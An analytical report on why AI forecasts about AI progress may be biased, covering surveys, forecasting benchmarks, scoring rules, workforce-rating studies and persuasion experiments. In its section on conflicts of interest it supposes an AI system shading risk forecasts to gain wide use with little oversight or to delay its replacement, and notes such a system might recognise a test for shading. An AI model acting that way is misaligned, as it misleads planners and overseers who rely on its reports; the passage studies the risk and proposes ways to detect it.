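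*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US adults and employees of the AI developer Anthropic, found a much larger gap. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the employees expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of US workers did.

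A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the survey sampled 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. When the researchers put the responses into an economic model, the median staff member's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public.

Selection could explain part of this gap, since people who doubt that AI will matter seldom join an AI company. Employees also have a financial interest in its success, but they have better evidence too. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Software work may benefit more than other work, in which case the staff could be right about their own jobs but wrong about other people's.

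The survey results don't distinguish between these explanations. The answers are forecasts for 2030, so they show that respondents disagree, but we can't yet tell who is wrong. If language models learn mainly from what AI companies and their employees publish, they will pick up that group's expectations, whether those are based on knowledge or hope.

### Outdated knowledge

People may use a language model for a year or more after its training text ends. Its information about AI may be even more out of date than the cut-off suggests, because people keep writing about events for years, so the training text includes relatively little about the last months before the cut-off.

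The size of the resulting error depends on the form of the question. Suppose an ability doubles every d months, and the model's knowledge is g months out of date. If it knows the rate of growth but mistakes the old level for the present one, its forecast for any future date will be too low by a factor of

2^(g/d).

Outdated knowledge can make a model's forecasts look much less accurate for amounts than for dates. If the model's knowledge is ten months old and an ability doubles every 3.6 months, its forecast of the ability's level would be nearly seven times too low. If the ability doubles every seven months, the forecast would be 2.7 times too low. In both cases, the date the model predicts for reaching a given level would be ten months too late.

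A model may also have learned an outdated rate of growth. Cotra knew the current horizon when she made her January forecast, but she still underestimated growth because she relied on the trend of earlier years. A model that started from last year's level and last year's trend would make both errors.

These errors are avoidable. A model that knows today's date and its own training cut-off can assume that progress continued in between and adjust its starting point. Recent news can directly correct its estimate of current capabilities, although a search can still return old pages that describe a superseded system as the best available.

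The machine-learning experiments could not reveal this problem, because Bansal and colleagues gave the models the current program and its score. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's predicted dates for scientific advances were six months too late, an error in the expected direction. But most of those advances were not about AI, and the test exaggerated how late the predictions were.

Researchers could measure the effect by asking a model for the best current score on a benchmark, first with no help, then with today's date, and finally with recent news. Comparing each answer with the actual best score would show how much of the error each addition removed. Researchers could also give the 2025 survey to a model whose training text ended before that year and compare its signed errors with those of the 421 people.

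Comparing a model's forecasts with and without access to news matters because two biases could cancel out. For example, promotional text might lead a model to predict every milestone six months too early, while outdated knowledge leads it to predict them six months too late. Without news, its dates would be right on average. Accurate, up-to-date news articles would remove only the second error, so the model's predictions would become six months too optimistic.

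## AI forecasters scored on real events

AI forecasters have improved quickly, and the best now predict ordinary events about as well as the best people do. As they improve, they should lose any bias that comes from ignorance or outdated knowledge. They could keep a bias that affects only their forecasts about AI, because questions about AI are a small share of most tests and barely change the overall score. Forecasters have no results to learn from for the most distant and most serious outcomes.

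### How AI forecasters compare with people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated from data such as share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked the median public forecast 22nd, down from second a year earlier. The best model then had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By April 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. In the July results, several systems matched superforecasters within the margin of error. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

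These results have two weaknesses. First, ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Second, forecasters receive the current market price with each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price and none had reliably beaten it. A system could therefore rank well by staying close to the price, and it would then share any bias in the market.

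Metaculus runs live contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. On a yes-or-no question, the AI team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
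| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

With a score of −20, the AI team would typically give the actual outcome 49% where the professionals gave it 60%; with a score of −0.26, it would give 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was far from significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the separate Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August.

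Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general chat models about six months behind these specialised systems.

### What search and purpose-built systems add

*AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model each search the news independently and produce a forecast. Another copy looks for disagreements among the forecasts and runs further searches to settle them. A formula then adjusts the final probability.

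Search greatly improved the system's forecasts on live questions. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, more than a year after its model's training data ended, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it (lower is better), while market prices scored 0.111. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so without search the system was often confidently wrong. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, much closer to the end of the training data, search improved the score only from 0.123 to 0.114. The live sample is small, but the contrast suggests that search matters more as a model's knowledge ages. Search should therefore help a great deal on questions about AI, where facts go out of date quickly.

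Purpose-built systems have also pulled ahead of simple ones. Metaculus enters dozens of its own systems, which all use the same short prompt with different models. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Giving a model more reasoning helped in all eight pairs Metaculus compared. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites a Metaculus estimate that a good system built around a model is worth about nine months of model progress.

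### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves that the Brier score is proper. The penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error, which is zero only when the forecast is exactly right.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules lack this property. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance could be scored with either the Brier score or the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better for both.

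| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster scored on the plain gap between forecast and outcome does best by claiming certainty. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that trading profit has a similar fault, because it depends on the size and timing of bets as well as on the forecasts. Metaculus's logarithmic score is proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect its best score by reporting the probability it actually believes.

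Developers can train a model with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. They ask it for a probability on a question that has already resolved, give it only information from before the outcome, and reward a low Brier score. After thousands of questions, the model's probabilities should be closer to how often events happen. Unlike preference training, this method scores forecasts against outcomes, so it would also penalise excessive optimism about AI if enough of the questions were about AI.

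Keeping the outcome hidden is difficult, though. Alur and colleagues asked a search tool for a company's share price with a cut-off of July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025. They estimate that 1.65% of their search results revealed later information, too little to change their scores much. But when they tried a different model, gpt-oss-120b, 17% of its searches leaked later information, affecting 57% of the questions, and it appeared to beat the market. A model trained on questions with such leaks would learn to find answers instead of forecasting them. Leaks would also hide any bias, because a model makes almost no error when its search results reveal the outcome.

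### Hedging towards 50%

Alur and colleagues found that models' forecasts are too close to 50%. In one example, they asked a model whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model calculated that the record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in a given week, which implies about a 99.5% chance of surviving the month, but its forecast was 97%. Some reduction from 99.5% was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell within that month.

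To correct for hedging, they raise the odds of every forecast to the power √3, or about 1.73:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^√3.

This is a version of Platt scaling, a standard way to recalibrate probabilities. It moves every forecast away from 50%:

| Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 80% | 92% |

On one set of ForecastBench questions, the correction improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind them to slightly ahead. The same correction also improves the superforecasters' forecasts, but the system stayed ahead even when Alur and colleagues chose the power that gave the superforecasters their best score.

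They suspect that preference training causes the hedging. However, the best power for the superforecasters was 1.72, almost the same as the power used for the AI system, and nobody trained superforecasters on raters' preferences. Averaging may explain part of the hedging in both cases. Each forecaster knows something the others don't, so the average is usually more cautious than a forecast based on all their knowledge combined. The best power for the AI system was higher, at 2.27, so the models may be doing some extra hedging.

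### Why one correction can't fix one topic

The hedging correction moves forecasts away from 50% regardless of topic, so it can increase or reduce a bias about AI. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for AI milestones are all ten points too high. If the true chance is 50%, the forecaster says 60%, and the correction raises this to 67%, which increases the error to 17 points. If the true chance is 30%, the forecaster says 40%, and the correction lowers this to 33%, which reduces the error to three points.

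A correction could also shift every forecast up or down by the same amount. Suppose 5% of questions are about AI, the forecasts on them are 0.25 too high, and the other forecasts are unbiased. The average signed error is 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the best single shift lowers every forecast by 0.0125. Forecasts about AI would still be 0.2375 too high, and the others would be 0.0125 too low on average.

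Removing the lean requires a separate correction for AI, fitted to resolved questions about AI, because corrections learned from other questions carry over imperfectly. Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1071 when they fitted their correction to the benchmark they were testing on, leaving out the question being scored, and a slightly worse 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different collection of questions.

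### How a large lean hides in a good score

The same example shows how little the lean would affect the overall Brier score. An error of 0.25 adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to the expected score on each AI question. If those are 5% of the questions, the overall score worsens by

0.05 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.003.

A lean of 0.25 is large. It would turn a 20% chance that AI reaches some milestone into 45%, and it matches the average error of Spiro's three models on technology questions. Yet its effect on the overall score is about the size of the smallest differences between leading forecasters:

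| Difference | Brier points |
|---|---|
| Lean of 0.25 on 5% of questions | 0.003 |
| AIA Forecaster ahead of superforecasters | 0.003 |
| AIA Forecaster's gain from correcting its hedging | 0.006 |
| Superforecasters ahead of the best model, April 2026 | 0.017 |

The lean would also be hard to detect in Metaculus's logarithmic score. Forecasting 45% when the true chance is 20% lowers the score on that question by about 14 points on average. If 5% of questions are affected, the average loss across all questions is only 0.7 points. That average loss is larger than the summer gap between the AI team and the professionals, but well within the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from −4.87 to +2.37.

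Solving this by adding questions would be slow. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 Brier points over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and that detecting half that advantage takes four times as many. Under their assumption about how much scores vary between questions, detecting a difference of 0.003 points would take about 15,000 questions.

The lean would be easy to see in the average signed error on AI questions alone. With 40 independent questions, the standard error would be about 0.06, so a lean of 0.25 would be about four standard errors from zero. Metaculus has already separated its spring results by question type and could also report signed errors by topic.

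### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

There are good reasons to expect better forecasters to lean less. Forecasters can improve on any topic by looking up how often similar events have happened, considering both outcomes and following the news. Better information also reduces the lean that comes from ignorance. If 30% of events happen, a forecaster whose forecasts go halfway from 50% to the true chances would have a lean of 0.10 from ignorance, while one whose forecasts go nine tenths of the way would have a lean of 0.02. When the leading systems are nearly tied, developers also have a reason to look for small gains, including those from improving forecasts on a single topic.

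A comparison of human forecasters supports this view. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The superforecasters' general forecasting skill seems to have made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

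Forecasts of AI progress are less encouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be slightly too optimistic. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

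That example alone is weak evidence, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Todd's results also come from a single period of unusually fast progress. Still, repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters can predict elections and wars well without predicting AI well. The forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas promotional text might lead them to overestimate it.

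Training on these results would raise a model's forecasts of AI progress. The forecasts would become more accurate if progress continued at the same speed, but too optimistic if it slowed, because the model would have learned from a period of unusually fast progress.

Forecasting skill may also fail to carry over to conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at these questions. The experts he spoke to expected the models to improve gradually.

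### Questions with no outcome to learn from

Feedback on AI forecasts comes mostly from questions that resolve soon. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. Many important questions about AI concern the next few decades, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

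A short-term record may not settle long-term disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate on the near-term questions, but their estimates of existential risk differed about tenfold. Their records so far give no reason to prefer either estimate.

Agreement between forecasters doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate. Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. The similar answers suggest that the systems reason much as a skilled person does, but all three could be wrong in the same way, and nobody will know before 2040.

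ForecastBench has included a short-term question about harm: whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. If the answer to such questions is "No" year after year, a model trained on them will learn to give low probabilities. Low probabilities would be correct while AI systems are too weak to cause such disasters, but the model would learn little about how the risk changes as those systems improve.

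A proper scoring rule doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction. People can score the forecast only if they survive, so the recorded outcome is always 0 and the Brier score is always p², where p is the forecast probability. A forecaster who honestly reports a 10% risk scores 0.01, while one who reports 0% gets a perfect score of 0. Training a model on such questions would therefore teach it to be optimistic about risk, even though the same rule rewards honesty on other questions.

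Researchers have some substitutes for real outcomes. Alur and colleagues scored forecasts on 1,750 open markets against current market prices, and the scores were 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. This works before a question resolves, but it rewards forecasters for agreeing with the market even where the market is wrong. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is also using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building a civilisation. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same point, change one decision and see the range of results. This gives them many outcomes for the kind of event that would happen only once in real life. It could show how much accuracy forecasters lose on questions about cause and effect, but not whether their beliefs about AI are too optimistic.

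## Relying on AI forecasts for decisions about AI

Researchers and policy organisations already use language models' judgements about AI in planning, mostly to rate which tasks AI can do. A bias in these judgements does harm only when it changes a decision, and pessimism can do as much harm as optimism. People who consult a chatbot often move towards its view, although covert arguments in everyday chats have had very little effect. The usual safeguards each catch some errors, but none reliably catches a bias that models and people share.

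### Where planners use models' judgements

To estimate AI's effect on work, researchers often take a list of the tasks in each job, have a model rate how much of each task AI could do, and add up the ratings. The ratings describe present abilities, but people use them to plan future staffing.

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks in the UK public sector. Excluding professions with staff shortages, it estimated that AI could save a sixth of workers' time, worth £41 billion a year in wages, or £37 billion after running costs. The paper suggested that the government could reinvest the money or cut the workforce by about a million. PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial* reports that a version of ChatGPT rated the tasks, and that experts objected to asking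 an AI how useful AI would be.

If the ratings made the savings look 25% larger than they were, the true saving would be about £33 billion a year. That is still far more than the £4 billion in running costs, so introducing AI would remain a good decision. On these long-run figures, the programme would lose money only if the savings were exaggerated about tenfold. Staff cuts leave much less room for error. If a government removed a million workers based on the same inflated estimate, AI would have saved only enough time to replace 800,000 of them.

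In a more detailed example, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job advertisements for *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*. They had eight models rate the share of each task that current AI could perform. Weighting salaries by these ratings gave a "technical opportunity" of £7.54 billion, out of a salary bill of £21.08 billion. They stress that this is not a forecast of savings, since it leaves out legal limits, the cost of checking AI's work and much else.

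The total depends on how highly the models rate the tasks. Raising every rating by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds about £0.2 billion. Fifteen human reviewers also rated 71 of the tasks, and their ratings were on average 0.039 higher than the models'. The same gap across all tasks would add £0.8 billion. The models' ratings therefore look slightly low, but the reviewers specialised in developing and evaluating AI tools for the Civil Service and may have been enthusiastic about AI. Older versions of two of the models gave ratings about 0.1 lower than the current versions. If all eight models had been that old, the total would have been about £2.1 billion smaller. Some of that difference is probably justified, because AI had improved and the older models were trained on data about weaker systems.

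The same lean would not affect another of the study's results, its grouping of jobs. Ledingham and colleagues sorted jobs into four groups, including one where AI might replace whole roles, by comparing each job's ratings with other jobs' ratings. Adding 0.1 to every rating would leave every job in the same group. But a lean that was stronger for some kinds of work, such as administration, could move jobs between groups.

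The ranking of jobs seems to contain useful information. In the second year after ChatGPT's release, occupations with ratings one standard deviation higher had 10.4% fewer job postings than expected. This doesn't prove that AI caused the shortfall, and it can't show whether the average rating is too high.

Ratings can also outlast the model that produced them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a study of working conditions published in November 2026, uses GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of jobs' exposure to language models, although the same dataset includes human ratings.

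Models have even helped to write advice on forecasting AI. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organisation RAND. The human researchers planned the review, checked its facts and references, and revised it. They noticed no consistent direction in the models' errors, but said the models might share blind spots. They also recommended that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, a standard that the developers of the three models could not meet.

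### What planners need from a forecast

Sarma and colleagues advise planners not to build a strategy around one predicted date for AGI. They recommend treating AI scenarios the way defence planners treat an invasion or a terrorist attack, which they prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. Some preparations, such as hiring technical experts and learning to evaluate AI systems, are worthwhile no matter when AGI arrives. Other choices depend on timing: strict near-term safety rules make most sense if powerful AI is close, while waiting to see how workers are affected makes most sense if it is not. Bias in forecasts of how fast AI will advance would mainly distort the choices that depend on timing.

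The review also recommends agreeing in advance which events should prompt a rethink, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Planners can then respond to what they observe and depend less on the forecast. They can't avoid forecasting entirely, because some responses take years to prepare. If a government waited for mass unemployment before designing retraining programmes, the help would arrive too late.

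### When a lean changes the decision

Suppose a government agency wants an AI system to manage part of the power grid. The agency can proceed now, or delay a year for testing that would remove the risk of a serious failure. The delay costs 12 units and a failure costs 100. If the probability of failure without the testing is p, the expected cost of proceeding is 100p, so the agency should delay whenever p is above 12%.

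The true risk is 15%, but the forecaster estimates 10%. The agency proceeds and faces an expected loss of 15 units, 3 more than it would have faced without the forecaster's optimism. The table compares this case with three others in which the forecast is also wrong by five percentage points.

| True risk | Forecast | Agency's choice | Better choice | Expected cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
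| 15% | 10% | Proceed | Delay | 3 |
| 30% | 25% | Delay | Delay | 0 |
| 8% | 3% | Proceed | Proceed | 0 |
| 10% | 15% | Delay | Proceed | 2 |

In the last row, a pessimistic forecaster leads the agency to spend 12 units to avoid an expected loss of 10. In real life, losses from too much caution are much easier to overlook than a failed power grid. Sarma and colleagues point out that such caution can discourage research and burden small companies more than large ones, and that nobody can count the inventions that never happened.

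In this example, a five-point lean causes a loss of at most 5 units, because it changes the decision only when the true risk is within five points of 12%. Larger leans do disproportionately more harm. Suppose the agency makes many such decisions, with true risks spread evenly between 0% and 40%. A forecaster who is five points too optimistic causes a mistake in one decision out of eight, with an average loss of 2.5 units per mistake, or about 0.31 units per decision. Doubling the lean doubles both the number of mistakes and the average loss from each, so the loss per decision quadruples to 1.25 units.

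An agency that knew about the lean could add five points to each forecast and lose nothing, so the harm comes from leans that nobody has measured.

Testing rarely removes all of a risk, so the agency really needs two forecasts, one for each choice. It should delay if

100 × (risk if it proceeds − risk if it delays) > 12.

If a year of testing only halved the 15% risk, it would save 7.5 units and lose 12. Proceeding would then be the right choice, and the forecaster's optimism would do no harm. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because planners can't tell from a single probability how much their actions would change it.

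Comparing conditional forecasts also cancels any bias that shifts both by the same amount. If the true risks are 30% without testing and 10% with it, a forecaster who gives 25% and 5% still gets the 20-point difference right. But a forecaster who is too hopeful about what testing can achieve will overestimate the difference. AI forecasters have tended to do worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

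Forecasts of how fast AI will progress can also influence the events they predict. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent to AI, which may speed up progress. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry worked to meet. A forecast that was too optimistic at first could therefore come true, and its signed error would not show that original optimism.

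### How far AI advice moves people

A biased forecast does damage only if someone follows it. If the agency's own staff correctly estimated the risk at 15%, they would choose to proceed only if the forecaster's estimate of 10% led them to lower their own to below 12%.

The main trial of AI advice in forecasting is now old. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants. Two assistants used GPT-4 Turbo, one told to follow the methods of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The third was a weaker model told not to give forecasts. The table shows the average error of individuals and of each group's median forecast, with and without the third question, which had an unusually large influence on the results.

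| Assistant | Individuals, all questions | Individuals, without question 3 | Group median, all questions | Group median, without question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Biased | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant's own forecasts were too high on all six questions, by between 13% and 471%. Yet people who used it were more accurate than those whose assistant gave no forecasts. This may have been because even a biased number helped them avoid wild guesses.

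The danger is clearer in the group medians, because wild guesses in opposite directions hardly affect a median, while a bias that everyone picks up from the same assistant shifts it. Without the third question, the median of the group with the biased assistant had almost twice the error of that of the group whose assistant gave no forecasts. Including that question reverses the result, so six questions are too few to settle the matter.

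Later studies have measured persuasion rather than forecasting accuracy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The researchers chose summaries that changed the tone a great deal, for example from negative to positive, but only 26.5% of all the summaries changed the tone. Even if each of those raised willingness to buy by the full 32 percentage points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about 8 points. Most of the models were also small or old.

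Telling people that a text comes from an AI may not make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Most participants believed the labels, but messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

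Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found the largest contrast in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

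The covert arguments failed partly because participants rarely encountered them. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

A planner who asks an AI for a forecast is in a different position, because the planner has raised the subject and wants an answer. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave half of them a balanced view and half a favourable one. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. However, opinions about social media are quite different from a probability in a planning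 document, which colleagues may check and dispute.

Two models with the same bias could also influence a decision to different degrees if one is more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

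### Conflicts of interest

AI developers gain when customers, investors and governments expect a lot from AI, and they control both their models' training and much of the evidence about progress. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases in which this affected tests of AI. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned of this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and entered it in a public ranking, but released a different version. Neither case shows that a developer biased its model's forecasts, but an AI forecaster that trusted inflated scores would overestimate progress even if it had no bias of its own.

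There are good reasons to doubt that developers would bias forecasts on purpose. Customers want accurate answers and may leave if they notice a slant. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, people who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, although the differences were small. A large company might even benefit from alarming forecasts, if they led to rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Most models also estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, and a company that wanted to reassure people would probably choose a lower figure.

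These arguments are weaker against a slant that nobody intends or notices. Velez and colleagues found that a reward model, which predicts the answers people prefer, scored covertly persuasive replies higher than openly persuasive ones. Preference training might therefore discourage obvious promotion of AI while leaving a subtle slant in place.

A more speculative concern is that an AI system with aims of its own could skew its forecasts to get the decision it wants. To do this, it would have to care about the outcome, realise that its forecast will affect the decision, and be able to change the forecast without anyone noticing. A system that wanted to be widely used with little oversight could then tell the agency that the risk was 10% when it believed it was 15%. It would be least likely to be caught on questions such as human extinction, where there would be no recorded outcome to check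 its forecast against.

There is some evidence that AI models can slant what they tell people. A written instruction was enough to make GPT-4 Turbo give biased forecasts, and another made the chatbot in the basic-income trial argue covertly for weeks. There is much less evidence that models have a motive to do this without being instructed. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, small models often chose actions that served an AI against its developers' wishes, but the dilemmas were hypothetical and none involved a forecast. A system's aims might also make its forecasts pessimistic, for instance if one aim were to delay the model that would replace it.

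Average errors would be a poor way to detect deliberate shading of forecasts. A system that lowered its estimate of risk by five percentage points on one important question in a hundred would change its average signed error by only 0.05 points. Researchers could instead ask the same question in separate chats and say in only one that a decision about deploying AI depends on the answer. A consistent difference between the answers would be suspicious whatever the true probability. Finding no difference would be less informative, because a system capable of shading its forecasts might also recognise the test.

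### What each safeguard can detect

Asking a forecaster both whether something will happen and whether it won't can detect a bias toward yes or no, and averaging the two answers corrects for it, but this method can't detect optimism. A forecaster who gave the grid project a 10% chance of failing and a 90% chance of not failing would pass the check, even though the true risk is 15%.

Supplying base rates can expose a forecast that ignores experience. If 6 of 40 similar projects failed, a forecaster who gives a new project a 10% chance of failure should explain why it is safer. But it can be hard to decide which projects are similar. Failures of older software may be a poor guide to a new kind of AI system, and an optimistic forecaster can always find a more encouraging set of examples. Models also readily repeat a base rate given in the question, so a sensible answer may show only that the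 model copied the number.

Scoring AI questions separately from other questions is the most direct test for bias about AI. It detects large biases quickly, but small ones take much longer. If the true risk is 15% on each question, it would take about 200 independent questions for a five-percentage-point bias to be two standard errors from zero. Independent questions about AI are scarce because so much of the evidence comes from METR. The measurements that Costa audited were equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Separate scoring also can't test forecasts on questions that won't resolve for decades.

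Asking several different models the same question shows how much the answer depends on the model. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same instructions for rating how far AI could help with British workers' tasks. The share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across models. A planner who had used only one model would not have known how uncertain that share was. The models agreed much more closely on how the jobs ranked.

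Agreement between models is harder to interpret, because they may all share the same error. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) warns that if researchers ask more models to settle disputed ratings, agreement among them may only show how models from 2026 tend to answer.

A panel should also include models of different ages. Henseke and colleagues found that switching between versions from one company changed the ratings as much as switching between companies did. Disagreement between old and new models would help reveal outdated knowledge, but not a promotional slant that both had learned.

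Human forecasters are a useful check only if they write down their estimates before they see the AI's. Otherwise a shared assistant could give everyone the same bias, as may have happened to the group medians in the 2024 trial. Forecasters on Metaculus showed no clear sign of moving towards the models' views soon after ChatGPT appeared, but that test was too small to rule it out. If people and models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. One person is a particularly weak check. Among the fifteen reviewers of Civil Service tasks, an individual's ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with the group's average. People can also share a bias with the models, especially if they work in AI or read the same news.

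For some decisions, planners can replace judgements with measurements. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced software developers 19% slower, while the developers believed they had become 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows why neither models' ratings nor users' impressions are a safe guide to productivity.

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the most important policy questions, and described a new unit to produce better research. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study, carried out alongside that unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity on common tasks. Such results could show whether AI models rate today's AI too generously. Someone planning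 for 2030 would still need a forecast of how quickly the results will change.
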